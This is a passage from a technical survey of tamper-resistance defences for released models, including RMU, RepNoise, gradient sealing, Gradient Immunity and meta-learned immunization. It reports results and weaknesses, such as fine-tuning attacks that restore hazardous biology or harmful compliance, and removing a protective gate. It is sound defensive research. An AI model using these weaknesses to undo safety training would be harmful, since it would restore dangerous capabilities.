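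To judge how much protection 40 per cent represents, we need to know how well a probe does without any defence. The best comparison would be the teacher, which is a filtered-data baseline because it trained only on benign images, but the students compared only the three defences. The supplement by Seo and colleagues gives a rough idea. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe recognised 65.4 per cent of images from a class that the network had never seen. The figures are not directly comparable, because that network had trained on nine classes instead of five and the probe had to choose among ten answers, but they suggest that a probe would have scored well above 40 per cent on an unprotected network.

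The test puts the unlearning baseline at a disadvantage because the attacker discards the last layer, where much of the unlearning may have taken place. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. One of them, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero and kept 99.0 per cent accuracy on the others. They then compared its features for the removed class with those of networks trained without that class, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. SCRUB scored 0.517, the original network before unlearning scored 0.580, and a new network trained without the class scored 0.800. A method that does well on the usual unlearning tests can thus leave features no closer to those of the filtered-data baseline than before.

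The student networks also differed in how long their teachers had trained. Misses stayed low with every teacher, but a student was accurate on benign images only if its teacher was. This makes sense because the student learns its benign features by copying the teacher's, while the target of −100 does not depend on the teacher. A defender could therefore get a working filter from a poor teacher, but the released model would not be very useful.

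### What the protection depends on

In the experiment, the defender's proxy data and the attacker's images came from the same dataset and the same five classes. Leakage might be much higher for an attacker with drawings or sharper photographs of dogs, but the students did not test this. They did point out that a defender often cannot list every possible misuse in advance.

The student may also block harmless images outside the benign set, because the training procedure gives them no target. It might treat a sheep like a deer, which it lets through, or like a horse, which it blocks. Someone adapting the network to farm animals could then find that it had lost the features they needed. The experiment did not measure this kind of benign retraining, which is the third requirement for a good defence.

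Even a perfect filter hides only the differences among malicious images, because a row of zeros still shows that an image is malicious. Cai and colleagues make a similar distinction between classes that a new classifier cannot recognise and classes that it cannot detect. Their example is a face-recognition service that has to delete one person. If the service turned only that person's photographs into zeros, anyone could identify the person by looking for zeros. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, too, a new layer could easily learn to separate the five malicious classes as a group from the five benign ones. Selective knowledge distillation therefore suits malicious tasks that sort malicious inputs into several categories, such as makes of car, but not tasks that only detect malicious inputs.

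Cai and colleagues' method, ERASE, avoids most of this problem by disguising the features. It moves the features of each image from a removed class to where those of a randomly chosen remaining class lie, and reshapes their spread to match. New classifiers then rarely recognise the removed classes. A second version, which uses statistics stored for every class before the deletion, also keeps detectors close to chance. But ERASE edits the features that a hosted service sends out and leaves the network unchanged. Anyone with the weights could compute the unedited features, so ERASE does not help a defender who wants to publish a model.

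Publishing the weights also exposes the main weakness of selective knowledge distillation, which is that it protects only one layer. The training constrains only that layer's output, so the layers below it still produce activations for malicious images, and an attacker can build on those instead. The students noted that someone could also use distillation to retrain the second-to-last layer to produce useful activations again. As future work, they suggested training every layer to output zeros for malicious images, although a network has to process an image to some extent before it can detect that the image is malicious.

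Their test did not include any attack that changes the earlier layers. In theory, full fine-tuning on images that are all blocked would fail just as training a new last layer does, because the gradients are zero throughout the network. But any images that leak through produce gradients for the earlier layers, which also process the blocked images. Changing those layers may make some blocked images active, and these then produce gradients too. The leakage m can therefore rise during the attack, so the limit calculated above applies only while the earlier layers stay frozen. Benign images in the attacker's training data could have the same effect, since the filter is designed to let them through. The difference between attacks that change the earlier layers and attacks that don't can be large, as it was when Deng and colleagues attacked non-transferable learning.

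The networks and images were also small, because the students had little computing power. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the results do not show whether a larger network could keep its leakage low on more varied images.

Two language-model defences from 2026 use related mechanisms. Li and colleagues' gradient-sealing method pushes selected pre-activations far enough below zero that they pass on little or no gradient. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a separate gate that blocks gradients from harmful examples and assume the attacker cannot remove it.

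## Activation-based defences in language models

Selective knowledge distillation works because a ReLU unit with a negative pre-activation passes on no gradient. Many language models use smoother activation functions that never switch off completely, so they need different defences. RMU and RepNoise change the activations that malicious text produces but do not limit gradients. Gradient-Sealed Unlearning is designed to shrink the gradients that pass through selected units, and Gradient Immunity is designed to reduce the gradients of malicious examples to exactly zero.

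Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. The next layer takes these hidden states as input, and the model predicts tokens from the last layer's hidden states.

### RMU: the same target for every malicious token

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model to give all malicious text the same meaningless hidden state. The defender picks one layer and a random direction u. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

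L = E‖h(x_mal) − cu‖² + α E‖h(x_ben) − h₀(x_ben)‖²

where h(x) is the hidden state for text x in the chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the hidden state that the original model would produce. The first term pulls malicious text towards the point cu, and the second keeps benign text where it was. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the benign term.

RMU grew out of CUT, a method Li and colleagues described in the preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark*. CUT used a more deliberate direction, the model's hidden state for a prompt that called it a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism minus its hidden state for a prompt that called it an expert. On Zephyr-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion weights, CUT lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per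 cent, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Linear probes on the hidden states of the model altered by CUT did little better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two questions from Yi-34B, a chatbot with 34 billion weights, took fewer than 50 steps before CUT was applied. With CUT, the search still failed after 2,500 steps. Neither test retrained the model, so neither measured its resistance to retraining.

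RMU makes a model answer badly because the later layers receive nearly the same input for every malicious token. Dang and colleagues show that next-token scores then become more random, producing wrong or nonsensical text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the effect as collapsing the hidden states to a single point. It also proves that, in the final layer, a low enough RMU loss removes nearly all statistical dependence between the hidden states and the next token.

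Collapsing all malicious inputs to a single point hides their differences as well as mapping them all to zero does. If the collapse were perfect, a new linear layer placed on top could learn only how common each answer is. But the collapse does not protect the layers below. In the notation used for the ReLU filter, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is Uᵀ(p − y), and no flat region stops it from reaching the layers that produce the hidden state. One training step can therefore start to separate the inputs again.

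*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests another reason why RMU is easy to undo. Much of the change RMU makes lies along the principal directions, in which hidden states vary most, and relearning easily reverses changes there. The paper's variant, RMU-MCU, removes these directions from the hidden state before computing the loss, so that training acts on the minor directions.

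Dang and colleagues found that RMU is less effective in middle and late layers because the loss fails to converge when hidden states are longer than c. Their Adaptive RMU adjusts the target to the length of the original hidden state. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) restates this target as β‖h₀(x_mal)‖u, where β is a fixed scaling factor.

### RepNoise: removing information from every layer

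Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, extended this kind of change to all layers. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

L = L_ben + α L_noise − β L_mal

L_ben and L_mal are the model's prediction errors on benign and malicious text. L_noise measures how far the distribution of hidden states for malicious text is from a normal distribution. In theory it is a KL divergence, but the implementation uses MMD, which needs only samples from each distribution. Raising L_mal alone mostly changes the last layers and leaves information about the malicious text in the earlier ones. L_noise is meant to remove that information, because hidden states with the same distribution for every text would contain no information about the text.

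Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates, then used a classifier to score its answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.05 with or without RepNoise. Afterwards it was 0.47 to 0.74 without RepNoise and 0.08 to 0.13 with it. MMLU accuracy fell by one percentage point, and the defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did.

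RepNoise depends on changing the early layers. Freezing the first ten layers or so while applying it removed the protection, and the later attack raised the harmfulness score to about 0.73. Freezing the last twelve layers made little difference.

The harmfulness score is a weak measure of ability. A network that started with random weights, and so had no prior knowledge, scored at least 0.82 after training on 10,000 examples because it had learned to imitate harmful answers. RepNoise's low scores still show that it made even this imitation difficult under the tested conditions.

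Those conditions were narrow. RepNoise protected against kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. It failed against harmful questions from another dataset, and higher learning rates or more data could also defeat it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues overturned the original conclusions in independent tests by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data.

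Results also vary between models. In the Gradient Immunity paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset, then measured how often they complied. RepNoise reduced compliance from 74 to 8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 55 to 53 per cent on Qwen3-14B.

### The idea behind gradient sealing

Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), published in September 2026, limits gradients more directly. It acts on gates, of which each layer of a Llama or Qwen model has thousands. A gate computes a pre-activation u = w·h from its weights w and its input h. It then applies the function SiLU and multiplies the result by another number computed from h. SiLU and its derivative are

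φ(u) = uσ(u), φ′(u) = σ(u) + uσ(u)(1 − σ(u)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The gradient for w is cφ′(u)h, where c stands for the remaining factors. If φ′(u) is close to zero for an input, training on that input hardly changes the gate's weights.

The derivative is 0.5 at u = 0, crosses zero near u = −1.3 and reaches −0.1 near u = −2.4, then fades to about −0.05 at u = −4 and about −0.001 at u = −9. A gate therefore has to go well below zero before it is reliably closed, and even then some gradient gets through. AdamW, which Li and colleagues used for their attacks, partly compensates for this because it rescales small gradients.

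Their argument for GSU starts from a bound on what an attacker can gain in one training step. Let S be a smooth score for the malicious task, θ the released weights, g the attacker's gradient and η the learning rate. For a small step,

S(θ − ηg) − S(θ) ≈ −η ∇S·g ≤ ηL‖Πg‖

Here L is the maximum rate at which S can change near θ, and Π keeps only the part of g along directions that affect S. The approximation omits an error that grows with η². A defence that only suppresses answers lowers S(θ) but may leave ‖Πg‖ large, in which case the attacker can still improve quickly.

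The bound covers a single small step, and it assumes that the directions relevant to the malicious task can be separated from the rest. The gradients may be quite different after hundreds of steps. GSU lowers pre-activations instead of reducing ‖Πg‖ directly, because this needs only ordinary gradients and avoids compute-intensive second derivatives.

### The stages of GSU

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the proxy data. In the supplementary experiments, this took 100 steps.
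2. Run the original and the copy on the same proxy texts. For each gate, average the increases in its pre-activation, counting any decrease as zero.
3. Find the layers with the largest total increase relative to the size of their pre-activations. In each of these layers, select the gates with the largest increases.
4. Discard the copy, go back to the original weights and train all of them with the loss below.

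L = L_sup + λ_s L_seal + λ_r L_ben

L_seal = E[ReLU(u − τ)²]

L_sup suppresses malicious answers and L_ben preserves benign performance. L_seal averages a penalty over the proxy texts and the selected gates, and τ is the negative threshold above which a gate is penalised. With τ = −4, a gate with pre-activation u = 1 adds a penalty of 25, while a gate at u = −5 adds nothing. Step 3 selects gates whose pre-activations rise during learning, since the seal pushes them in the opposite direction.

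Li and colleagues tested whether proxy data can identify the right places to intervene. In the 2-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-2B, the units that changed most on proxy data also tended to change most when the model was trained on separate attack data (rank correlation 0.62). Blocking all training updates through the top 10 per cent of units in each layer reduced the attacker's gain by 24 per cent, more than blocking the same number of random units. Most of the learning could therefore take other routes.

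### What GSU achieved

The main experiments used unfamiliar facts about 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, much like the earlier relearning test of NPO and RMU. The defender and the attacker had either the same 200 question-answer pairs or separate sets of 200 about the same authors. The score is again the share of each answer that the model predicts correctly. The table gives this score, in per cent, after five epochs of attack and its highest value at any checkpoint where the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original usefulness.

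| Model | Epoch 5, undefended | Epoch 5, separate data | Epoch 5, same data | Highest usable, undefended | Highest usable, separate data | Highest usable, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.33 | 12.40 | 8.34 | 50.08 | 27.87 | 20.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.41 | 19.89 | 9.39 | 50.75 | 3.77 | 2.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.63 | 18.03 | 8.88 | 53.68 | 86.17 | 2.64 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.69 | 4.44 | 3.13 | 6.84 | 5.03 | 3.95 |
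| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.36 | 21.81 | 9.31 | 66.12 | 59.40 | 30.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.92 | 92.85 | 45.08 | 98.53 | 98.39 | 96.11 |

GSU's clearest success was on Llama-3.2-1B. With separate data, it lowered the highest usable score from 50.08 to 27.87, compared with 49.59 for RMU and 53.16 for RepNoise. Across all six models, GSU ranked first or second among nine defences in 34 of 36 comparisons.

A highly ranked defence may not give useful protection. On Qwen3.5-9B, when the attacker had separate data, the defended model learned slightly more by epoch 5 than the undefended one. When the attacker had the defender's data, GSU halved the epoch-5 score, but the attacker still reached 96.11 per cent with a usable model. Real attackers will rarely have exactly the defender's examples, so the results for separate data are more relevant. Even these results may overstate the protection, because both datasets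 covered the same authors.

The highest usable score also depends on how long the model stays above the usefulness threshold during the attack. On Llama-3.2-3B with separate data, this score fell to 3.77, although the average score over the first three epochs was 8.21. The model must therefore have dropped below the threshold during at least one of those epochs. The attack still taught it the malicious facts, but damaged its other abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defended model scored 86.17, which is worse than the undefended model's 53.68. This could be because the defended model stayed useful for longer, so that later checkpoints with higher scores counted.

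Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP, where the defence had to remove knowledge the model already had. After 125 attack steps, biology accuracy was 65.4 per cent without a defence, 34.1 with GSU, 34.8 with RMU and 35.7 with RepNoise. On the computer-security questions, accuracy was 43.8 per cent without a defence, 30.2 with GSU and 31.1 with the best older method. The older methods therefore protected the model nearly as well as GSU. The attack was also light, using about 1.2 million tokens over its full 150 steps, while the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 250 times as many.

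All of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The choice of settings may also have favoured GSU. In the supplementary tests, Li and colleagues chose GSU's settings using the results of attacks on the same attacker data, but used default settings for the other methods.

### How far the seal closed the gates

The supplementary tests examined the mechanism in 308 selected gates in each of four layers of Qwen3.5-2B. GSU lowered the average size of the SiLU derivative by about 23 per cent on the attacker's texts, from 0.400 to 0.308. The reduction was about 24 per cent on the defender's texts and 11 per cent on benign ones. Most gates stayed open, with only 3.3 per cent of pre-activations on the attacker's texts below the threshold of −4, up from 0.4 per cent in the original model.

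Ten epochs of attack undid much of this change. The average derivative rose back to 0.374, and the share of pre-activations below the threshold fell to 0.6 per cent. The gates were still less responsive than those of a model trained and attacked the same way without the seal, which had an average derivative of 0.419.

The effect on learning was small. The table shows how the score changed during the attack, in per cent.

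| Version | At release | After 10 epochs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.02 | 6.87 | 0.85 |
| GSU without the seal | 4.61 | 5.75 | 1.14 |
| Full GSU | 3.38 | 5.38 | 2.00 |

Full GSU had the lowest score throughout, but its score also rose the most. Its advantage came from starting lower, which is weak evidence that it resists learning. Even the undefended model learned almost nothing from this attack, so the test provides little evidence about stronger ones.

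Sealing randomly chosen gates worked less well than sealing selected ones. Over the first five epochs, the average score was 4.17 per cent with full GSU and 5.22 per cent with random gates. This supports the selection procedure, although the comparison used only one random set.

GSU did better on benign retraining. After two epochs of training on economics texts, three defended models had losses within 0.005 of their undefended counterparts'. Li and colleagues then attacked Qwen3.5-2B, and the defended model finished at 5.06 per cent and the undefended one at 6.50 per cent, so the harmless training had not removed the defence's advantage.

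### Gradient Immunity: the cubic layer

GSU leaves some gradient in every gate. Gradient Immunity (Huang et al., August 2026) aims to remove the gradient completely by adding a component after the model's last transformer layer. Gradients for all earlier layers have to pass through this component, so an example that it blocks cannot change those layers.

The component's main part is the cubic layer. Treat a hidden state h as a row of D numbers and let W be a fixed, symmetric D × D matrix. The layer's output is

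O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h = sh

where s = hWhᵀ is a single number. The layer keeps the direction of h and multiplies its length by s. If G is the gradient that arrives from the layers above, the gradient that the cubic layer passes down is

∂L/∂h = (Ghᵀ)hWᵀ + (hGᵀ)hW + (hWᵀhᵀ)G

For a symmetric W this simplifies to 2(G·h)hW + sG. Every term contains hW, so the whole gradient is zero when hW = 0.

The defender therefore needs a matrix W for which hW is zero on malicious text but not on benign text. To build one, the defender collects hidden states from malicious examples and finds their null space, which is the set of all directions perpendicular to every collected state. If the columns of V are a basis for this space, then hV = 0 for each malicious hidden state h. Setting W = VVᵀ makes W symmetric and gives hW = hVVᵀ = 0.

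### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the defender's malicious examples have hidden states (1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 0). The only direction perpendicular to both is the third axis, so V has one column, (0, 0, 1). W is then zero except for a 1 in its bottom-right corner. For any h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), this gives hW = (0, 0, h₃) and s = h₃². The table shows what the cubic layer does to three hidden states when the gradient from above is G = (1, 0, −1).

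| | Known malicious text | New malicious text | Benign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0.02) | (1, 2, 0.5) |
| s | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| O(h) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.0008, 0.0004, 0.000008) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.125) |
| Gradient passed down | (0, 0, 0) | (0.0004, 0, 0.0788) | (0.25, 0, 0.25) |
| ‖hW‖/‖h‖ | 0 | 0.009 | 0.218 |

The known malicious text produces no gradient. The new malicious text lies just outside the protected region, so some of its gradient remains.

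The layer also changes the hidden states that the rest of the model receives. To reverse this, Huang and colleagues add an inverse adapter, which needs no training. If y = sh, then yWyᵀ = s³, so the adapter can recover h with

h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

For the benign text, y = (0.25, 0.5, 0.125) and yWyᵀ = 0.015625. Its cube root is 0.25, and dividing y by 0.25 gives back (1, 2, 0.5).

### Why the forward signal survives

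The inverse does not work for the known malicious text. Every hidden state h with hW = 0 becomes a row of zeros, from which the adapter cannot recover the original state. Exact blocking would therefore destroy the signal that the model needs to answer or refuse.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by building W from the directions in which malicious hidden states have the smallest components (those with the smallest singular values), rather than from an exact null space. Almost no hidden state then gives exactly zero. If h were (1, 2, 0.001) in the example, s would be one millionth, and the adapter would multiply the output by a million to recover h. In their tests on 500 benign samples, the most likely next token always matched the original model's. They acknowledge that a version closer to the exact null space would need a different design.

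This solution changes what blocks the gradient. When s is not zero, the cubic layer and the adapter together return exactly the hidden state they received. By the chain rule, they also pass the gradient back unchanged, because the adapter enlarges it by as much as the cubic layer shrinks it. The two layers would therefore block the gradient only if the software stopped gradients inside the adapter.

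In practice, the training software blocks learning with an explicit rule. It computes r(h) = ‖hW‖/‖h‖ and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.01, the rule would block both malicious texts in the example and let the benign one through. Huang and colleagues set τ to the largest ratio among the defender's malicious examples, so the rule blocked all of them.

### Attack success and blocked examples

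Huang and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with about 100 harmful training examples per attack. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The safe-pass rate is the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate lets through.

| Model and data | Before attack | After attack, undefended | After attack, gated | Safe-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
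| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

The gate blocked all of the harmful reference examples, and attack success did not change in any of the six tests. This was almost inevitable, because the defender had already used the attacker's training examples to build the gate or set its threshold. The attacker also trained only the last five transformer layers, which all lie below the gate, so no harmful example could produce a gradient for any weight being trained. The tests confirm that the gate works as designed, but not that it would stop an attacker with new data.

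There is some evidence that the method could generalise. On BeaverTails, harmful examples that Huang and colleagues had not used to build W still tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones. But the ratios overlapped, so blocking every harmful example also blocked 21 per cent of the harmless ones for Qwen and 31 per cent for Llama. If someone retrained the model for a benign task, it would learn nothing from those harmless examples through the gated layers.

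The method can also cover only a limited number of malicious examples. Each new one can introduce hidden states that point in new directions, until no direction is perpendicular to all of them. An exact null space existed for at most 91 examples in the easiest case and 13 in the hardest, though the approximate version handled more. With a threshold that blocked 95 per cent of the harmful examples on Qwen and BeaverTails, the approximate version let through all harmless examples when built from 200 harmful ones, and more than 60 per cent when built from 500.

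Examples that pass the gate can also weaken it, because they change the layers that produce the hidden states. Huang and colleagues continued to train the gated Qwen model on data that differed from what they had used to set the threshold. At the lowest of three learning rates, the gate behaved almost as before. At the middle rate, it still blocked every harmful example but let through only 59 per cent of the harmless ones. At the highest rate, it blocked no harmful examples.

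### What the gate requires after release

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change most of the model but cannot remove, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component. They call this a partially protected open-weight release. The provider might enforce the protection by, for example, using encryption or merging the component with other parts of the model.

An ordinary release of downloadable weights does not meet this condition, because the attacker runs the training software and can change any part of the model, including the rule that sets gradients to zero. The component's accuracy makes this weakness worse because the model's outputs are almost the same with or without it, so removing it leaves the attacker with the original model's abilities and no resistance to retraining.

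As a possible remedy, Huang and colleagues trained a single transformer block to do the work of both the inverse adapter and the block that follows it. Deleting the cubic layer would then give the new block inputs it had not learned to handle. They describe this as a preliminary feasibility check, and it would require a different arrangement from the main tests, where no transformer block follows the gate. For now, the method is better suited to fine-tuning as a service, where the company can keep the gate in place.

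## Training against a simulated attacker

RMU, RepNoise and GSU change a model's activations or gradients before release, and the defender finds out only afterwards whether retraining still works. A more direct approach is to retrain the model on the malicious task many times during preparation and adjust its starting weights until this retraining works poorly. Henderson and colleagues proposed this method in 2022 for task blocking. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, by Li and colleagues, describes it as the typical form of immunization.

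### The inner and outer loops

The scheme consists of two nested loops. The inner loop imitates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on malicious data. The outer loop changes the weights from which the copy starts, so that the fine-tuning ends badly. Together they solve

minimise over θ: L_ben(θ) + λ E[R(θ_K)]

with θ₀ = θ and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L_mal(θₖ)

Here θ denotes the weights the defender will release, and θ_K denotes the copy's weights after K steps of simulated attack. R is a penalty that is high when the attack succeeds, and E averages it over attacks with different data and settings. The simplest penalty is −L_mal, which is high when the attacked copy makes few errors on malicious data. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to benign performance.

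One round of training works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights θ.
2. Choose a simulated attack, including its malicious data and learning rate, and train the copy for K steps.
3. Compute R for the copy, using malicious examples that the simulated attack did not train on.
4. Work out how R would change if the starting weights changed, and add the gradient of the benign loss.
5. Move θ one step in the direction that lowers the total, discard the copy and start again.

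GSU also trains a disposable copy, but only once, to choose which gates to seal. Here every update of θ requires a new simulated attack, so the method takes a lot of compute. Zloczower and colleagues found this structure in six of the fifteen defences they surveyed. The six differ mainly in how they simulate the attack and which penalty they use.

### Reversing MAML

The two loops come from meta-learning, which trains a network to be good at learning later tasks. A well-known example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. With one practice step per task, it solves

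minimise over θ: Σ Lᵢ(θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ))

where Lᵢ is the loss on practice task i. Only the loss after the practice step counts, so the starting weights may perform poorly as long as they learn quickly.

For the malicious task, the defender wants the opposite. Reversing the sign of that task's loss and adding the ordinary benign loss gives

minimise over θ: L_ben(θ) − λL_mal(θ − η∇L_mal(θ))

This is the two-level objective with K = 1 and R = −L_mal. It favours starting weights from which malicious training still ends with a high loss. The MIT students used the same principle for their reversed meta-learning on CIFAR-10, but a new last layer could still partly learn the malicious classes.

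The benign term measures performance before any retraining, so it protects benign performance but does not keep the model easy to adapt to new harmless tasks. A defender could add MAML's original term for such tasks, with its sign unchanged.

### The second-order gradient and its shortcut

Step 4 is the difficult part, because the starting weights affect R only through the simulated attack. For an attack of one step, the chain rule gives

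gradient of R with respect to θ = (I − ηH) ∇R(θ₁)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_mal. The Hessian describes how the gradient for each weight changes when any other weight changes. For an attack of K steps, the formula contains K such factors, one for each step.

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without building the full matrix, but this adds computation to every simulated step. The software also has to store or recompute the intermediate results of the whole attack.

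The first-order shortcut replaces every factor (I − ηH) with I. The defender computes an ordinary gradient at the attacked copy's final weights and applies it to the starting weights. This needs no second derivatives and no record of the earlier steps. Deng and colleagues used the shortcut in SOPHON and acknowledged that it may make the method less accurate.

The two-weight network from the discussion of release scores shows what the shortcut leaves out. Its output is wu, and the attacker wants an output of 1. Suppose w = 0, u = 1 and the attacker's learning rate is 0.1. The table shows how far one defensive update meant to raise the malicious loss would move each weight, per unit of the defender's learning rate.

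| Gradient used by the defender | Change in w | Change in u |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated attack | −1.00 | 0 |
| One simulated step, first-order shortcut | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| One simulated step, exact gradient | −0.82 | −0.18 |

Lowering w makes the released model worse at the malicious task, but the attacker can raise it again. Lowering u makes that recovery slower, because the gradient for w is proportional to u. Without a simulated attack, the update only lowers w. The exact gradient also lowers u, while the shortcut lowers u half as much because it ignores how u changes the size of the attacker's step. In this example, the shortcut therefore puts more of its update into worsening the starting score and less into slowing the attacker's learning than the exact gradient does.

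### Task blocking and MLAC

The original results for MLAC, IMMA, SOPHON, TAR and Booster date from 2022 to 2024. They are now mainly of historical interest because later tests used attacks the developers had not tried.

To measure task blocking when data are scarce, Henderson and colleagues calculate the released model's advantage over a random network. For n malicious examples, it is

advantage(n) = max score(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max score(f(θ_random, Dₙ))

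where f is a training procedure, Dₙ is the set of examples, and each maximum is over the procedures the attacker can afford to try. Blocking succeeds if the advantage is zero or negative. The definition allows the attacker to search for good settings, so a defence cannot pass by resisting one badly chosen learning rate.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) strengthens the simulated attacker in two ways. First, it trains the attacker's new last layer and learning rate to make the attack succeed, while the outer loop trains the rest of the network to make the attack fail. Second, it fits the best linear adjustment to the attacked copy's outputs before measuring the loss. Without this adjustment, on a task with only two labels, a network could get a very high loss by always giving the wrong label, which an attacker could undo by swapping the labels.

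Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The benign task was to identify a person's profession from a biography, and the malicious task was to identify their gender. After 50,000 outer steps, they attacked the model in 50 trials with different settings and repeated this search six times. The protected model learned the malicious task about as slowly as a random network, even when the attack lasted up to 1,000 steps, although the simulated attacks had lasted only 16. The method had no apparent effect after fine-tuning when it used neither simulated steps nor the correction for reversed answers.

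MLAC also kept the model accurate at identifying professions. But the outer loop had trained on that task directly, and the experiment did not test whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

### IMMA for image generators

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied the two loops to text-to-image models. People usually adapt these models by training a small set of parameters φ, such as a LoRA correction or the representation of a new word. IMMA therefore separates φ from the model's own weights θ:

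maximise over θ: L_mal(θ, φ*), where φ* minimises L_mal(θ, φ)

The two losses use separate samples of malicious images. The outer loop changes only the cross-attention layers, which combine the text prompt with the image. The inner loop takes one gradient step per round, starting from the previous round's φ, so the simulated attacker's training accumulates as the defence proceeds. When Zheng and Yeh restarted φ each round, later fine-tuning succeeded.

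The IMMA paper reports a test on ten versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each of which had already lost the ability to draw one kind of object. The researchers fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 20 images of that object, then used a classifier to check the pictures it generated. On average, the classifier recognised the object in 45.5 per cent of pictures without IMMA and 2.2 per cent with it. For parachutes, IMMA reduced the figure from 91.0 per cent to zero.

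Average recognition of the remaining nine kinds of object also fell, from 70.6 to 49.3 per cent, and in the version protected against garbage trucks it fell from 63.8 to 25.5 per cent. IMMA was less consistent when the attacker used DreamBooth, a method that retrains part of the model on a few photographs. For one chair, the protected model learned to produce pictures more like the original than the unprotected model did.

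### SOPHON

SOPHON extended the approach to longer simulated attacks and changed the loss. When the penalty is −L_mal, the outer loop can keep making the answers worse through larger and larger updates, because the cross-entropy gradient grows with the error. Deng and colleagues found that training with this penalty sometimes failed completely.

They replaced it with two losses that the outer loop minimises. If p is the predicted probability of the correct class, inverse cross-entropy is

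L_ICE = −log(1 − p)

Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score equals p. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.01, this gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.01, while the size of the ordinary cross-entropy gradient rises from 0.1 to 0.99. The updates therefore become smaller as the defence succeeds. The other loss moves the predictions towards equal probabilities for all C classes:

L_KLU = −(1/C) Σ log(C pⱼ)

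This loss is zero when the predictions are uniform. It does not need labels, so it suppresses every classification task on the chosen images. L_ICE uses labels and can target one task, such as identifying race from photographs of faces, while leaving another, such as identifying gender, largely intact.

In each of 800 rounds, SOPHON updates the model once against simulated attacks and once to restore its benign performance. The attacks last 50 steps and use Adam with varied learning rates and batch sizes. Some keep the model's last layer and others replace it. The penalty adds up the losses at every point along each attack, so poor performance on the malicious task only at the end is not enough.

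SOPHON's main test used the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tasks as the attack on non-transferable learning described earlier. SOPHON lowered accuracy on the benign task from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent. After 20 epochs of full fine-tuning, the protected model scored 13.3 or 15.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on whether the attacker replaced the last layer. A linear probe scored 10.4 per cent. Full fine-tuning had brought both the undefended network and the network protected by non-transferable learning to about 85 per cent.

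For image generators that learn to predict the noise in a picture, Deng and colleagues used a loss that pushes the model's output towards zero, which is a useless prediction. After 20 epochs of training on faces, the protected generator had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. Its error on the benign images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

The main attack on the classifier used a training algorithm called Momentum, while the simulated attacks had used Adam. Adam was more effective than Momentum against the defence. After another 30 epochs, it brought the protected classifier to 75.6 per cent accuracy, and a third algorithm, Adadelta, reached 78.8. SOPHON had trained against Adam, so unfamiliarity cannot explain Adam's success. However, the Adam attack ran for roughly 12,500 steps, compared with 50 in the simulated attacks.

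Even then, SOPHON made the attacker train for about ten times as many epochs as a model trained from scratch would have needed to converge. But the attacker's final model was at least ten percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data, so SOPHON had not removed the pretrained model's advantage in data.

### TAR for language models

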